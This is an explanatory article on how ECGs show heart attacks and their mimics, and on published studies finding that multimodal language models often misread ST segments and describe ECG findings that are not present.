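# False heart-attack diagnoses and invented ECG findings in language models

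## How an ECG shows a heart attack, and what can look like one

Multimodal language models, which accept images or signals as well as text, can write an interpretation of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors take when a patient arrives with chest pain. They sometimes diagnose an acute heart attack when the ECG is normal or shows a condition that only resembles one. They may also support the diagnosis with findings that are not in the ECG, such as lowered ST segments in the leads facing away from the supposed injury.

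### The tracing and the millimetre criteria

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. The machine uses their voltages to compute twelve traces, called leads, each of which records the heart's electrical activity along a different direction. Leads I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF lie in the frontal plane, which divides the front of the body from the back. Leads V1 to V6 run across the chest from the breastbone towards the left armpit. Doctors read neighbouring leads together because they show the same wall of the heart. Leads II, III and aVF show the inferior wall, which rests on the diaphragm; V1 to V4 show the front; and I, aVL, V5 and V6 show the left side.

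On an ECG, each heartbeat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike called the QRS complex when the ventricles activate, and a broader T wave when the ventricles recover. In a healthy heart, the ST segment, which runs between the QRS complex and the T wave, lies near the baseline because all the ventricular muscle is at roughly the same voltage. When a coronary artery is blocked, the muscle deprived of blood differs in voltage from the healthy muscle beside it, so current flows between them and the ST segment shifts. If the injury extends through the full thickness of the heart wall, the ST segment rises in the leads facing the injury.

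Doctors measure the rise in millimetres on the grid of the ECG paper. At the standard calibration of 10 mm to the millivolt (Empendium's *Standard Electrocardiography*), one millimetre is 0.1 mV. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint statement of the European, American and world cardiology societies by Mills, Newby and colleagues, gives the current thresholds for an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI). They require new ST elevation in at least two neighbouring leads, measured at the J point, where the QRS complex ends. The threshold is 1 mm in most leads. In V2 and V3, where many healthy people have some elevation, it is 2.5 mm for men under 40, 2 mm for older men and 1.5 mm for women of any age. Misreading the height by one small square, or 1 mm, can therefore change the diagnosis. The thresholds apply only if the patient has neither left ventricular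 hypertrophy nor left bundle branch block, both of which move the ST segment by themselves.

The decision is urgent because heart muscle beyond a blocked artery keeps dying until the artery is reopened with a catheter or clot-dissolving drugs. Guidelines recommend an ECG and a STEMI diagnosis within ten minutes of first medical contact (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*). Blood tests can't reliably confirm the diagnosis that early. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is still below the diagnostic limit during the first few hours in about one in six patients with ST elevation, according to Mills and colleagues. So a doctor often has to call out the catheterisation team based on the ECG and the patient's account alone. A wrong reading can cause a false activation, which is a call-out for a patient with no blocked artery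 to treat, or it can leave a blocked artery untreated while heart muscle dies.

### How good the criteria are, and why some researchers want others

Three numbers describe how accurately a reader, human or machine, interprets ECGs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader calls negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive reading, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the factor by which that reading multiplies the odds of disease.

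In a study by Akar and colleagues, five emergency specialists read ECGs from 36 patients who had all gone on to angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries with dye. Twenty-four had an acutely blocked artery, and the specialists, by majority vote, identified 16 of them, a sensitivity of 66.7%. They correctly ruled out a blockage in 11 of the other 12, a specificity of 91.7%. The likelihood ratio for a positive reading is therefore 0.667 / 0.083, or 8. In this sample the odds of a blockage were 2 to 1 before the ECG was read, and a positive reading raised them to 16 to 1. If only one patient in twenty had a blockage, the same reading would raise the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. The likelihood ratio is imprecise because it depends on a single false alarm. A second would have halved it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 53.

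Specificity also depends heavily on who the people without the disease are. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested the millimetre criteria on 304 patients for whom staff had already called out the catheterisation team, and found a specificity of 51.7%. They cite an earlier study by Herman and colleagues, of patients with suspected acute coronary disease, in which the specificity was 97.7%. The corresponding likelihood ratios are about 1.4 and 14. Most of the difference is probably because the people with healthy arteries in Cooper's sample had tracings or symptoms that had already made staff suspect a heart attack. A model's specificity on mostly normal ECGs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on tracings that resemble a heart attack.

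Cardiologists worry more about the low sensitivity of the STEMI criteria. *Reevaluating STEMI* (Ayyad, Albandak and colleagues, 2025) puts their sensitivity for an acutely blocked artery at 43.6%. Patients whose blockage does not raise the ST segment far enough are labelled non-STEMI and typically wait about a day for angiography. According to the review, 25–30% of non-STEMI patients turn out to have had a blocked artery, and their mortality is roughly double that of other non-STEMI patients. Mills and colleagues accept a similar figure of up to one in four.

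Some researchers would therefore drop "ST segment" from the name of the disease. Their alternative, occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), is a heart attack defined by an acutely blocked artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria. *From ST-Segment Elevation MI to Occlusion MI* (Aslanger, Meyers and Smith, 2024) describes the change as classifying the patient's artery instead of the tracing. Doctors looking for OMI still use ST elevation, but they also look for subtler patterns. One is the de Winter pattern, in which ST segments start below the baseline and slope up into tall, symmetrical T waves. Another is ST depression in V1 to V3, which can be the main sign of an infarction at the back of the heart, where no standard lead is placed. In the review by Ayyad and colleagues, sensitivity rises to 78.1% when such patterns are included.

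Opponents point to trials in which early angiography did not help non-STEMI patients. Proponents answer that many of those trials excluded people with continuing pain. They add that in one large study "early" meant an average of 16 hours after arrival, by which time the muscle at risk would have died. No randomised trial has settled the dispute. Mills and colleagues keep the STEMI category but accept that several OMI patterns may count as STEMI equivalents.

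The choice between the STEMI and OMI definitions determines which of a language model's answers count as errors. A harmless tracing with 2 mm of ST elevation in the right leads meets the STEMI criteria, so "STEMI" is a defensible reading of the tracing even though it misdiagnoses the patient. OMI studies also differ in which patients they count. They grade flow in the artery on the TIMI scale, from 0 for none to 3 for normal. Akar and colleagues counted an acute blockage or any flow below grade 3, while Cooper and colleagues also counted patients with an acute culprit lesion and normal flow if their troponin had risen to a very high level.

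### Why a rise in one lead means a fall in another

Reciprocal ST depression is a lowering of the ST segment in leads that face away from an injury. At any instant the ST shift has a size and a direction in the frontal plane, and each limb lead records the part of the shift that lies along its axis. By convention, 0° points to the patient's left and positive angles turn downwards, towards the feet. Lead III points to +120°, down and to the patient's right, and lead aVL points to −30°, up and to the left. The two are 150° apart, almost opposite. A shift of 2 mm along lead III, typical of an inferior infarction, therefore has a component of 2 × cos 150° = −1.7 mm along aVL. The depression in aVL is the same shift measured from the other side, so it doesn't take a second injury to explain it.

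The ECG shows a slightly smaller fall, −1.5 mm, because of how the machine calculates the leads. Leads I, II and III are differences between two limb electrodes. If LA, RA and LL are the voltages at the left arm, right arm and left leg, then I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA and III = LL − LA. Lead aVL compares the left arm with the average of the other two limbs: aVL = LA − (RA + LL)/2. Emanuel Goldberger, a New York doctor, introduced leads of this second type in 1942. *A brief review*, a history of electrocardiography, records that their signal was small and that Goldberger found a way to augment it, hence the "a" in the name. Even so, the augmented leads record at about 87% of the scale of the other three (√3/2, if the limb electrodes form an equilateral triangle), so a fall of 1.7 mm appears as 1.5 mm. Novosel et al. (1999), in *Corrected formula for the calculation of the electrical heart axis*,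 warned that combining the two types without a correction can give a wrong result.

The definitions also yield an exact identity. Subtracting III from I gives 2LA − RA − LL, which is twice aVL. So

aVL = (I − III)/2.

This is arithmetic on three voltages, so it holds at every instant in every heart, without any assumption about triangles or angles. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* describes software that uses the same relations to compute the other four limb leads from leads I and II alone. The ST levels in I and III therefore determine the ST level in aVL, which lies below the baseline exactly when the ST segment is higher in III than in I.

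The table shows this calculation for two ST shifts of equal size. The first points along lead III, and the second points along lead II, which is close to the usual direction when the whole surface of the heart is inflamed.

| Lead | Direction | Formula | 2 mm shift along III | 2 mm shift along II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0° | LA − RA | −1.0 mm | +1.0 mm |
| II | +60° | LL − RA | +1.0 mm | +2.0 mm |
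| III | +120° | II − I | +2.0 mm | +1.0 mm |
| aVR | −150° | −(I + II)/2 | 0 | −1.5 mm |
| aVL | −30° | (I − III)/2 | −1.5 mm | 0 |
| aVF | +90° | II − I/2 | +1.5 mm | +1.5 mm |

Both patients meet the STEMI criteria in the inferior leads. Leads I and aVL distinguish them, which is why doctors give so much weight to reciprocal depression in aVL. Anyone can also check a claim about aVL against leads I and III. For example, if a written reading reports 1 mm of ST elevation in both I and III, along with ST depression in aVL, at least one of those statements is false.

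The check has limits. Many printouts show leads I to III in one column and the augmented leads in the next, so the beats being compared are different. Measurement errors of half a millimetre in both I and III can also shift the calculated value for aVL by up to half a millimetre. The check would not detect an invented ST depression in V2, because no combination of limb leads determines V1 to V6.

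### The main mimics

A mimic is a condition or normal variant whose ECG resembles a STEMI although no artery is acutely blocked. By Mills and colleagues' rule of thumb, ST elevation in an infarction is usually confined to the territory of one artery and often accompanied by reciprocal depression, while in pericarditis and early repolarisation it is often spread across many leads without reciprocal change. According to *The Hospitalist's ST-segment elevation*, reciprocal depression appears in all inferior STEMIs but only 70% of anterior ones, so its absence is much weaker evidence against a STEMI when the elevation is in the chest leads.

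Early repolarisation is the most common and most benign mimic, a normal variant in which the ST segment starts above the baseline. *Navigating Diagnostic Difficulties*, a case report on a young patient, cites a textbook figure of up to 90% for benign ST elevation in young men. The raised segment is usually concave, like a smile, and is most visible in the chest leads. A small notch or slur often marks the end of the QRS complex. Repeat ECGs over minutes or hours are the most useful way to tell the two conditions apart, because the ST segment should change during an infarction but mostly stays the same in early repolarisation.

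Pericarditis is inflammation of the sac around the heart. It irritates nearly all of the heart's surface, so the ST segment rises in many leads and falls chiefly in aVR, as in the last column of the table. It often also lowers the PR segment, the flat stretch before the QRS complex. *PR depression with multilead ST elevation and ST depression in aVR* reports a set of criteria from Rossello and colleagues that includes ST elevation in at least seven leads, ST depression in no more than one, and a raised PR segment in aVR. The set identified pericarditis with a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 85.3%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. A reader who mistakes the lowered PR segment for the baseline will see ST elevation where there is none or overestimate it, so the cardiologist David Spodick advised measuring from the stretch between the T wave and the next P wave. A heart attack can also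 look like pericarditis, as it did in the PR-depression case, where the patient had a blocked circumflex artery.

Left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber that often follows years of high blood pressure, produces very tall and very deep QRS complexes, and these abnormal complexes shift the ST segment. The shift tends to be in the opposite direction to the QRS, so the ST segment moves up in V1 to V3, where the QRS points down, and down in the left-sided leads, where the QRS points up. The result can look like an anterior infarction with reciprocal depression. Readers judge the ST shift against the size of the QRS complex before it and compare the ECG with an old one if there is one. No simple rule has been shown to work in routine use. Cooper and colleagues found that hypertrophy was among the most common causes of false activation at their hospital.

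Left bundle branch block works in a similar way. The signal reaches the left ventricle late and by an indirect route, so the QRS complex widens and the ST segment again shifts in the opposite direction. Here doctors do have a rule, the Sgarbossa criteria, for identifying ST shifts that the block cannot explain. Mills and colleagues list them as ST elevation of at least 1 mm in the same direction as the QRS complex, ST depression of at least 1 mm in V1, V2 or V3, and ST elevation of at least 5 mm in the opposite direction to the QRS complex. A later version replaces the 5 mm threshold with a proportion. In Ayyad and colleagues' description, elevation is suspicious when it exceeds a quarter of the depth of the S wave, the downward part of the QRS complex.

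Pre-excitation, often called Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, is rarer. An extra strand of conducting tissue lets the signal reach part of the ventricles early. This shortens the PR interval, and the QRS complex begins with a slurred upstroke called the delta wave. Because the muscle activates in an unusual order, it also recovers in an unusual order, which can shift the ST segments up or down. A delta wave that points downwards can be mistaken for a Q wave, a sign of dead muscle. The reader can recognise pre-excitation by the short PR interval and the slur if they look at the start of the QRS complex before what follows it.

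An old heart attack can leave a thin, bulging scar, called a ventricular aneurysm, that keeps the ST segment elevated for years in the leads over it. This is perhaps the most awkward mimic, because the patient did have a heart attack, but in the past. Deep Q waves in the same leads and T waves that are small relative to the QRS complex suggest a scar rather than a new heart attack. An earlier ECG with the same appearance is stronger evidence than either.

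Mills and colleagues also list myocarditis, Brugada syndrome (an inherited rhythm disorder), pulmonary embolism, high blood potassium, hypothermia and raised pressure inside the skull among the conditions that can look like a heart attack on an ECG. An ECG may not be enough to distinguish a heart attack from Takotsubo syndrome, a sudden, usually reversible weakening of the heart that often follows severe stress. *ECG differences and ECG predictors in patients presenting with ST segment elevation* found less reciprocal depression in Takotsubo syndrome than in STEMI, but no ECG criterion that reliably separated the two.

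### When the reciprocal depression is real and the artery is open

Reciprocal depression can help a reader catch an infarction whose ST elevation is too slight to meet any threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* examined 96 ECGs from patients with OMI, many of which conventional software had called normal. Reciprocal change, counting T waves as well as ST segments, was the most frequent sign, present in 73 of the 96.

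How strongly reciprocal ST depression supports a diagnosis of heart attack depends on what else is on the tracing. Brady, Perron and colleagues (2002), in *Reciprocal ST segment depression*, studied 171 emergency patients with chest pain and ST elevation. ST depression somewhere on the tracing had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 34% for infarction. The likelihood ratio was just under 1, so the finding did not help distinguish patients with an infarction from those without. They then removed the 71 patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, bundle branch block or a pacemaker rhythm. In the remaining 100, sensitivity was 69% and specificity 93%, and the likelihood ratio rose to about 10. The study is small and defined infarction by an older troponin test, not by the state of the artery. The difference is still large, and it makes sense because those three conditions lower ST segments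 on their own. In emergency patients with ST depression, Brady (2004), in *Electrocardiographic ST Segment Depression*, attributed 43% of cases to hypertrophy and 26% to acute coronary disease.

Reciprocal ST depression can appear even when the arteries are open and the patient has no confounding condition. *Dr. Smith's ECG Blog's Found down, CPR, pulse regained. Here is the ED ECG* describes a man in his sixties whom bystanders found collapsed in a park. His ECG showed ST elevation in I and aVL and ST depression in III, the mirror image of the inferior pattern in the table. It met the STEMI criteria, and he went for emergency angiography. The doctors found only mild coronary disease, and four troponin tests over five hours and the motion of his heart on ultrasound were all normal. The blog diagnosed normal-variant ST elevation and concluded that reciprocal ST depression does not confirm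 OMI, because it sometimes accompanies such variants. Some of the blog's editors are leading advocates of OMI, and the post promotes Queen of Hearts, a neural network trained to detect OMI on ECGs, but neither fact gives much reason to doubt the angiogram or the troponin results. *Regional Pericarditis Mimicking Inferior Myocardial Infarction following Abdominal Surgery* reports a comparable patient with inferior ST elevation, anterior ST depression and no culprit artery. These are single cases, so they cannot show how often this happens.

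Experts do not always agree on whether ST depression is reciprocal. In *A 30-something with acute chest pain*, another post on the same blog, a man in his thirties had inferior ST elevation, with slight ST depression and an inverted T wave in aVL. His coronary arteries were clean. Stephen Smith, who runs the blog, described "some reciprocal ST depression", but Ken Grauer, one of its editors, argued in the same post that there was none. He reasoned that the QRS complex in aVL was mostly negative and a T wave normally follows the direction of its QRS complex, so a shallow inversion there would be expected in a healthy heart.

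The disagreement is partly about a measurement and partly about a cause. A reader can measure whether the ST segment in aVL lies below the baseline with a ruler, and check the result using the identity above. Whether a depression is reciprocal to an injury is an inference, and two good cardiologists may differ on it. A language model that reports "reciprocal ST depression in aVL" can therefore be wrong in two ways. It has invented the finding if the segment is level. If the segment is low but the artery is open, the depression is real but the model has inferred too much from it.

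### A picture or a signal

A model can receive an ECG in two forms. One is a digital signal, which is a list of voltages. A ten-second recording of twelve leads at 500 samples a second contains 60,000 numbers, each with a known lead and time. Finding the ST level in aVL then only requires locating the J point and subtracting the baseline voltage from the voltage there.

General-purpose chatbots usually receive an ECG as an image, which may be a printout, a screenshot or a photograph, as they did in the comparison by Akar and colleagues. Before measuring anything, the model has to identify which trace belongs to which lead, where the baseline runs and how large a millimetre is in the image. It also needs the calibration mark, because some printouts are drawn at half the usual height, so a 1 mm elevation on them represents 0.2 mV.

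Software can also convert an ECG image back into a waveform. Cooper and colleagues ran Queen of Hearts on waveforms recovered this way, and had to exclude two patients whose tracings were too poor to convert. When conversion fails, such software produces no reading, whereas a chatbot can write a fluent report on an image it cannot measure.

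## How well language models see the ST segment

A language model cannot process a picture directly. When a user uploads an ECG to a chatbot, a second network called the vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and the language model writes its interpretation from those. The model can correctly report a 1 mm shift in the ST segment only if the numbers preserve it. In published tests, chatbots have read the ST segment poorly, often worse than a rule that gives the same answer every time, though the reason is less well established.

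### From picture to tokens

The software shrinks the picture if it exceeds the model's size limit, then cuts it into square patches. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for Claude users gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels and calls each patch a visual token. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for most of its recent models. Both companies limit the number of patches per picture.

In the usual design, the encoder multiplies the colour values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector (a list of numbers), then adds a code for the patch's position. Further layers update each vector using the others, so a patch's vector can also reflect the patches around it. A final layer converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the model processes them together with the user's question. The makers of commercial chatbots do not publish the details of their encoders,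 so individual products may differ.

Shrinking a picture destroys detail because it merges several pixels into one. Encoding the picture as vectors does not have to lose detail, since a patch of 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each contains 2,352 numbers, and the vectors in large models are often thousands of numbers long. The detail a vector keeps depends on what the encoder's training rewarded. Chatbots can read small print, so their encoders evidently keep marks a few pixels wide when the training task requires them. Probably few training tasks require the height of one line above another to the same precision.

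### How many pixels a millimetre gets

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* uses an A4 page as an example. For Claude models before version 4.7, including Claude Opus 4.6, the software reduces the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels. The page is 210 mm wide, so each millimetre spans 924/210, or 4.4, pixels. If an ECG fills the page at the standard scale, a 1 mm ST elevation, enough to meet the STEMI threshold in most leads, is 4.4 pixels high.

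At that size, each patch covers a square about 6.4 mm on a side, or a quarter of a second of recording across and 0.64 mV high. An ST segment lasting 80 milliseconds is 2 mm long, or 9 pixels. If the line is two pixels thick, raising it by 1 mm lightens about 18 of the patch's 784 pixels and darkens another 18. The model also has to compare the segment with the baseline, which may lie in a different patch.

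The table applies the published resizing rules to an A4 ECG scanned at 300 dots per inch.

| Model | Page after resizing | Pixels per mm | Width of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 1,086 × 768 | 3.7 | not stated |
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,307 × 924 | 4.4 | 6.4 mm |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,048 × 1,448 | 6.9 | 4.6 mm |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,296 × 1,623 | 7.7 | 3.6 mm |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 3,508 × 2,480 | 11.8 | 2.7 mm |

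These are best cases. If the ECG fills only half the width of a photograph, each millimetre gets half as many pixels. The rules also describe programming interfaces, and the chat websites may resize pictures differently. Google's *Media resolution* gives token counts for its Gemini models instead of pixel sizes. The default for both Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 is 1,120 tokens per image, and the highest setting is 2,240. Spread evenly over an A4 page, 1,120 tokens would each cover a square about 7.5 mm wide.

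A wide QRS complex is easier to see than an ST shift, but not much larger. Doctors call a QRS complex wide from about 120 milliseconds, which is 3 mm at the usual paper speed of 25 mm per second. A complex that widens from 90 to 160 milliseconds grows by 1.75 mm, or about 8 pixels on the older Claude models, less than twice the height of a 1 mm ST shift. Size may matter less than the fact that a wide QRS changes the shape of the largest feature on the tracing, appears in every lead, and can be recognised without finding the baseline.

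The companies themselves warn about fine visual detail. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends keeping dense scans at their original size because this preserves small visual signals "that often get lost". OpenAI also lists precise spatial localisation, such as identifying chess positions, as a weakness of its models, and Anthropic describes the locations Claude reports as approximate.

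### Thirteen ECGs, five times each

The most detailed comparison of individual reading tasks is by Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*. In March 2026 they gave 13 ECGs to five chatbots through the chatbots' ordinary websites. They submitted each ECG five times, each time in a new conversation, and asked seven questions. The heart rate question required a number, and the other six had fixed options. The options for the ST segment and T wave were normal, ST elevation, slight lateral ST depression, inverted T wave and not assessable. They compared the answers with their own agreed reading.

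| Model | ST/T correct | QRS width correct | Six questions, mean | Mean Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 27.7% | 90.8% | 64.4% | 0.605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 87.7% | 64.6% | 0.513 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 66.2% | 52.3% | 0.727 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20.0% | 78.5% | 58.2% | 0.198 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 36.9% | 78.5% | 64.9% | 0.030 |
| Always the commonest answer | 61.5% | 84.6% | 75.6% | – |

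The last row shows the score of a rule that ignores the ECG and always gives the most common correct answer in this sample. No model matched it on the ST segment and T wave, or on the average of the six questions. Only ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on any question, and both did so on QRS width. The margin there was small because the rule's answer, "narrow", was correct for 11 of the 13 ECGs.

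Eight of the 13 ECGs had a normal ST segment and T wave, so 40 of each model's 65 ST/T answers were about normal tracings. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 each gave 13 correct answers in total, so each was wrong in at least 27 of those 40. Stelling and colleagues do not break the errors down further, so some of these wrong answers may have been "not assessable" instead of an invented abnormality.

The last column of the table measures whether a model repeats itself. Fleiss' kappa compares how often the runs agree with how often they would agree by chance:

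κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Five runs on one ECG make ten pairs, and P is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over the ECGs. If four runs answer "normal" and one answers "elevated", six of the ten pairs agree, so that ECG contributes 0.6. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the model drew its answers at random in its usual proportions. A model that answers "normal" 80% of the time and "elevated" 20% would agree with itself by chance in 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa is 1 when the runs always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

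The kappa formula doesn't include the correct answer, so Claude Opus 4.6 could be both the most consistent of the five models and the least accurate. On the ST segment and T wave, its kappa was 0.645 and its accuracy was 20%, so it tended to give the same wrong answer to the same ECG. A doctor who asked it a second time as a check would often have received false reassurance. Taking a majority vote over several runs would have helped little, because voting only removes errors that vary from run to run.

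ERNIE 5.0 had the highest average accuracy but a kappa close to zero, which is possible because one answer was correct for most of the ECGs. A model that ignored the tracing and randomly answered "regular" four times out of five would have a kappa of about zero and still get the rhythm right 71% of the time. Kappa can also mislead when a model almost always gives one answer, because chance agreement is then so high that one or two different answers can lower kappa. ChatGPT-5.3 had a kappa of only 0.126 on rhythm, although its accuracy of 83.1% was almost exactly what it would have been if the model had answered "regular" every time.

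Stelling and colleagues used only 13 ECGs, one with ST elevation and one with ST depression, so their results describe only how the models did on those 13. Counting ECGs instead of answers, they put the uncertainty around an accuracy of 50% at about 24 percentage points either way. They did not test the differences between models for significance. The results do not establish which model is best, and they cannot show how often any of them would report a STEMI that is not there.

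### Missed changes and false ones on a hospital ward

Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, used 70 ECGs from consecutive patients on the heart rhythm ward of the University Medical Center Göttingen. They tested six general chatbots in July and August 2025: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. In January 2026 they added PULSE-7B and ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2, two smaller models already fine-tuned on ECG images. They prompted the models to go through the tracing lead by lead and not to rely on shortcuts.

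Fourteen of the 70 ECGs had ST deviation large enough to suggest poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Most of the general chatbots missed nearly all of them. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" for every patient. Claude Opus 4.1 found none of the 14 and ChatGPT-5 found two, with one false alarm each. Gemini 2.5 found three but raised 13 false alarms among the other 56 patients. Its likelihood ratio was (3/14) / (13/56), or 0.9, so a "yes" from Gemini 2.5 gave almost no information about whether the ST segment had moved.

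Additional training on ECGs did not solve the problem. ECG-Instruct-Llama-3.2 detected 13 of the 14 ST deviations but also reported ST deviation in 46 of the 56 patients who had none, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Models that could hardly tell patients with ST deviation from those without it ranged from never reporting it to reporting it in most patients. A low false-alarm rate in a test like this may mean only that the model rarely reports the finding.

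The Göttingen results also weaken the idea that chatbots detect a wide QRS complex well. The general chatbots' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 46.4% to 67.8% on this task, and guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT-4 called 41 of 45 normal complexes wide. The hospital prints its ECGs at 50 mm per second, twice the usual speed, which makes everything look twice as wide. The prompt stated the speed, but a model that ignored it would make this mistake, though the study did not test that explanation.

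Kamalanathan (2026), in *How well do large language models interpret ECGs?*, reports more favourable scores. On 70 ECGs from a series of teaching books, Gemini averaged 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, ChatGPT-4o 6.0 and Claude 5.4. Two reviewers compared each answer with the textbook diagnosis without knowing which model had written it. The models would probably do worse on a ward, because teaching books tend to use clear examples and the training data may have included these cases or descriptions of them. Even on the textbook ECGs, all three models were weak on bundle branch block, a common cause of a wide QRS complex.

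### Lost detail or missing skill

Stelling and colleagues call it "plausible" that vision encoders weaken the faint, pixel-level features needed to read the ST segment and T wave, while preserving coarser ones such as QRS width. Soubh and colleagues similarly suggest that their models misjudged some intervals because shrinking and cutting up the image may have removed the detail. The companies document the shrinking, but the loss inside the encoder is conjecture, and neither group varied the resolution to see whether accuracy changed. One could test this directly by shifting the ST segment of one ECG by known amounts and submitting each version at several sizes.

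Some of the models' errors do not fit this explanation. Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between heartbeats irregular, which a reader can usually see across the whole strip. Nine of the Göttingen patients had it without a pacemaker rhythm, and no general chatbot detected more than one of them. Shrinking an A4 page to 924 pixels also would not hide the beats needed to measure heart rate. At 100 beats a minute, the QRS complexes are 15 mm apart, or about 66 pixels on the older Claude models, so a reader can count them. Yet the average heart-rate error in the study by Stelling and colleagues ranged from 15 beats a minute for ChatGPT-5.3 to 47 for Grok 4.1.

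Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) provide better evidence in *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*. They asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 1,488 ECG images normal or abnormal. They also trained four convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, on about 11,900 other ECGs from the same hospital. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal ECG a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The language models scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the convolutional networks 0.92 to 0.94. On ECGs from elsewhere, the convolutional networks scored about 0.85.

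All of them worked from the same images, each of which fitted two columns of ten-second traces into a width of at most 1,280 pixels. At 25 mm per second, two such columns need 500 mm of paper, so each millimetre had at most about 2.6 pixels. Under OpenAI's published rules, GPT-5.2 accepts images of this size without shrinking them, so resizing cannot explain its score. The images contained enough information to separate most normal ECGs from abnormal ones, but the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2's encoder lost that information or its language model failed to use it. The experiment is also weak evidence about the ST segment, because "abnormal" covered every diagnosis in the collection except a normal ECG.

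Many of the errors in that study were normal ECGs called abnormal. With grid lines in the image, GPT-5.2 called 83% of the abnormal ECGs abnormal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 38% of them abnormal. Calculating from each model's precision, GPT-5.2 also called about 83% of the normal ECGs abnormal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 35%. Adding the grid lines did not make either model noticeably better at telling the two groups apart, although grid lines show the scale and should help with measurement. With them, GPT-5.2 said "abnormal" more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro said it less often.

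In an older study, *Assessing the performance of zero-shot visual question answering* (2025), Seki, Kawazoe and colleagues separated errors in reading the images from errors in reasoning. In February 2024, they asked the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT to classify 928 ECG images as normal, abnormal heartbeat, heart attack or previous heart attack, and to explain each choice step by step. It chose correctly about 30% of the time. A cardiologist then checked whether the medical knowledge in each explanation was correct, whether the description matched the image and whether the conclusion followed from the description. A second cardiologist reviewed those judgements.

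Most of the model's errors were in describing the image, and mistakes in medical knowledge and logic were infrequent. On abnormal ECGs the model usually left out the abnormality, and on normal parts of the tracing it often described abnormalities that were not there. Wrong descriptions were also common when the final choice was correct, so counting correct diagnoses would have missed them. That version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may make a different mix of errors. The study still shows that a model can reason competently from its own incorrect description of an image.

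Training seems to matter at least as much as resolution. PULSE-7B also receives ECGs as images and turns them into visual tokens, but its developers trained it on a large collection of ECG images with questions and answers. *LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists its AUC on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, as 0.82, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task. Visual tokens can therefore carry much of the diagnostic information in an ECG. PULSE-7B's advantage was smaller on the Göttingen ward, where its overall balanced accuracy was 64.4% and ChatGPT-5's was 61.8%. It did no better than ChatGPT-5 on ST deviation there.

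All these results come from models older than the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 families. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic receive more pixels per millimetre, as the first table shows, while Gemini 4 has the same default number of tokens per image as Gemini 3. GPT-6 Astra should read ST segments much better from a full-size scan than from a reduced one if lost detail was the main problem, but only slightly better, if at all, if the models lacked training on ECGs.

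### Models that receive the signal

Even when a model receives the ECG as a digital signal rather than an image, its encoder has to turn the voltages into tokens. The encoder in Agarwal and colleagues' LEAP-LLM cuts each lead into 99 overlapping stretches of time and processes the leads separately. The developers first trained it to reconstruct hidden parts of the waveform, which forces it to learn the shape of the trace. One branch then summarises each lead over time, giving 12 tokens, and another summarises all the leads at each moment, giving 99. The user's question influences what both branches pick out. The language model thus receives 111 tokens per ECG, against 2,879 for PULSE-7B. LEAP-LLM still scored slightly higher on PTB-XL, with an AUC of 0.84, although both systems used the same language model, so the number of tokens alone does not determine how much of the ECG a model can use.

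Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the language model used the leads it should. For patients with an inferior infarction, they replaced the tokens for leads II, III and aVF with average values from the whole collection. This lowered the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer by 50.5%, while replacing the tokens for V1 to V4 lowered it by only 6.8%. For patients with an anterior infarction, the same replacements lowered it by 5.5% and 55.0%, respectively. The model's answers therefore depended on the relevant leads of the individual patient. The test does not show that the model measured the ST segment in those leads, because an infarction also changes the QRS complex and T wave.

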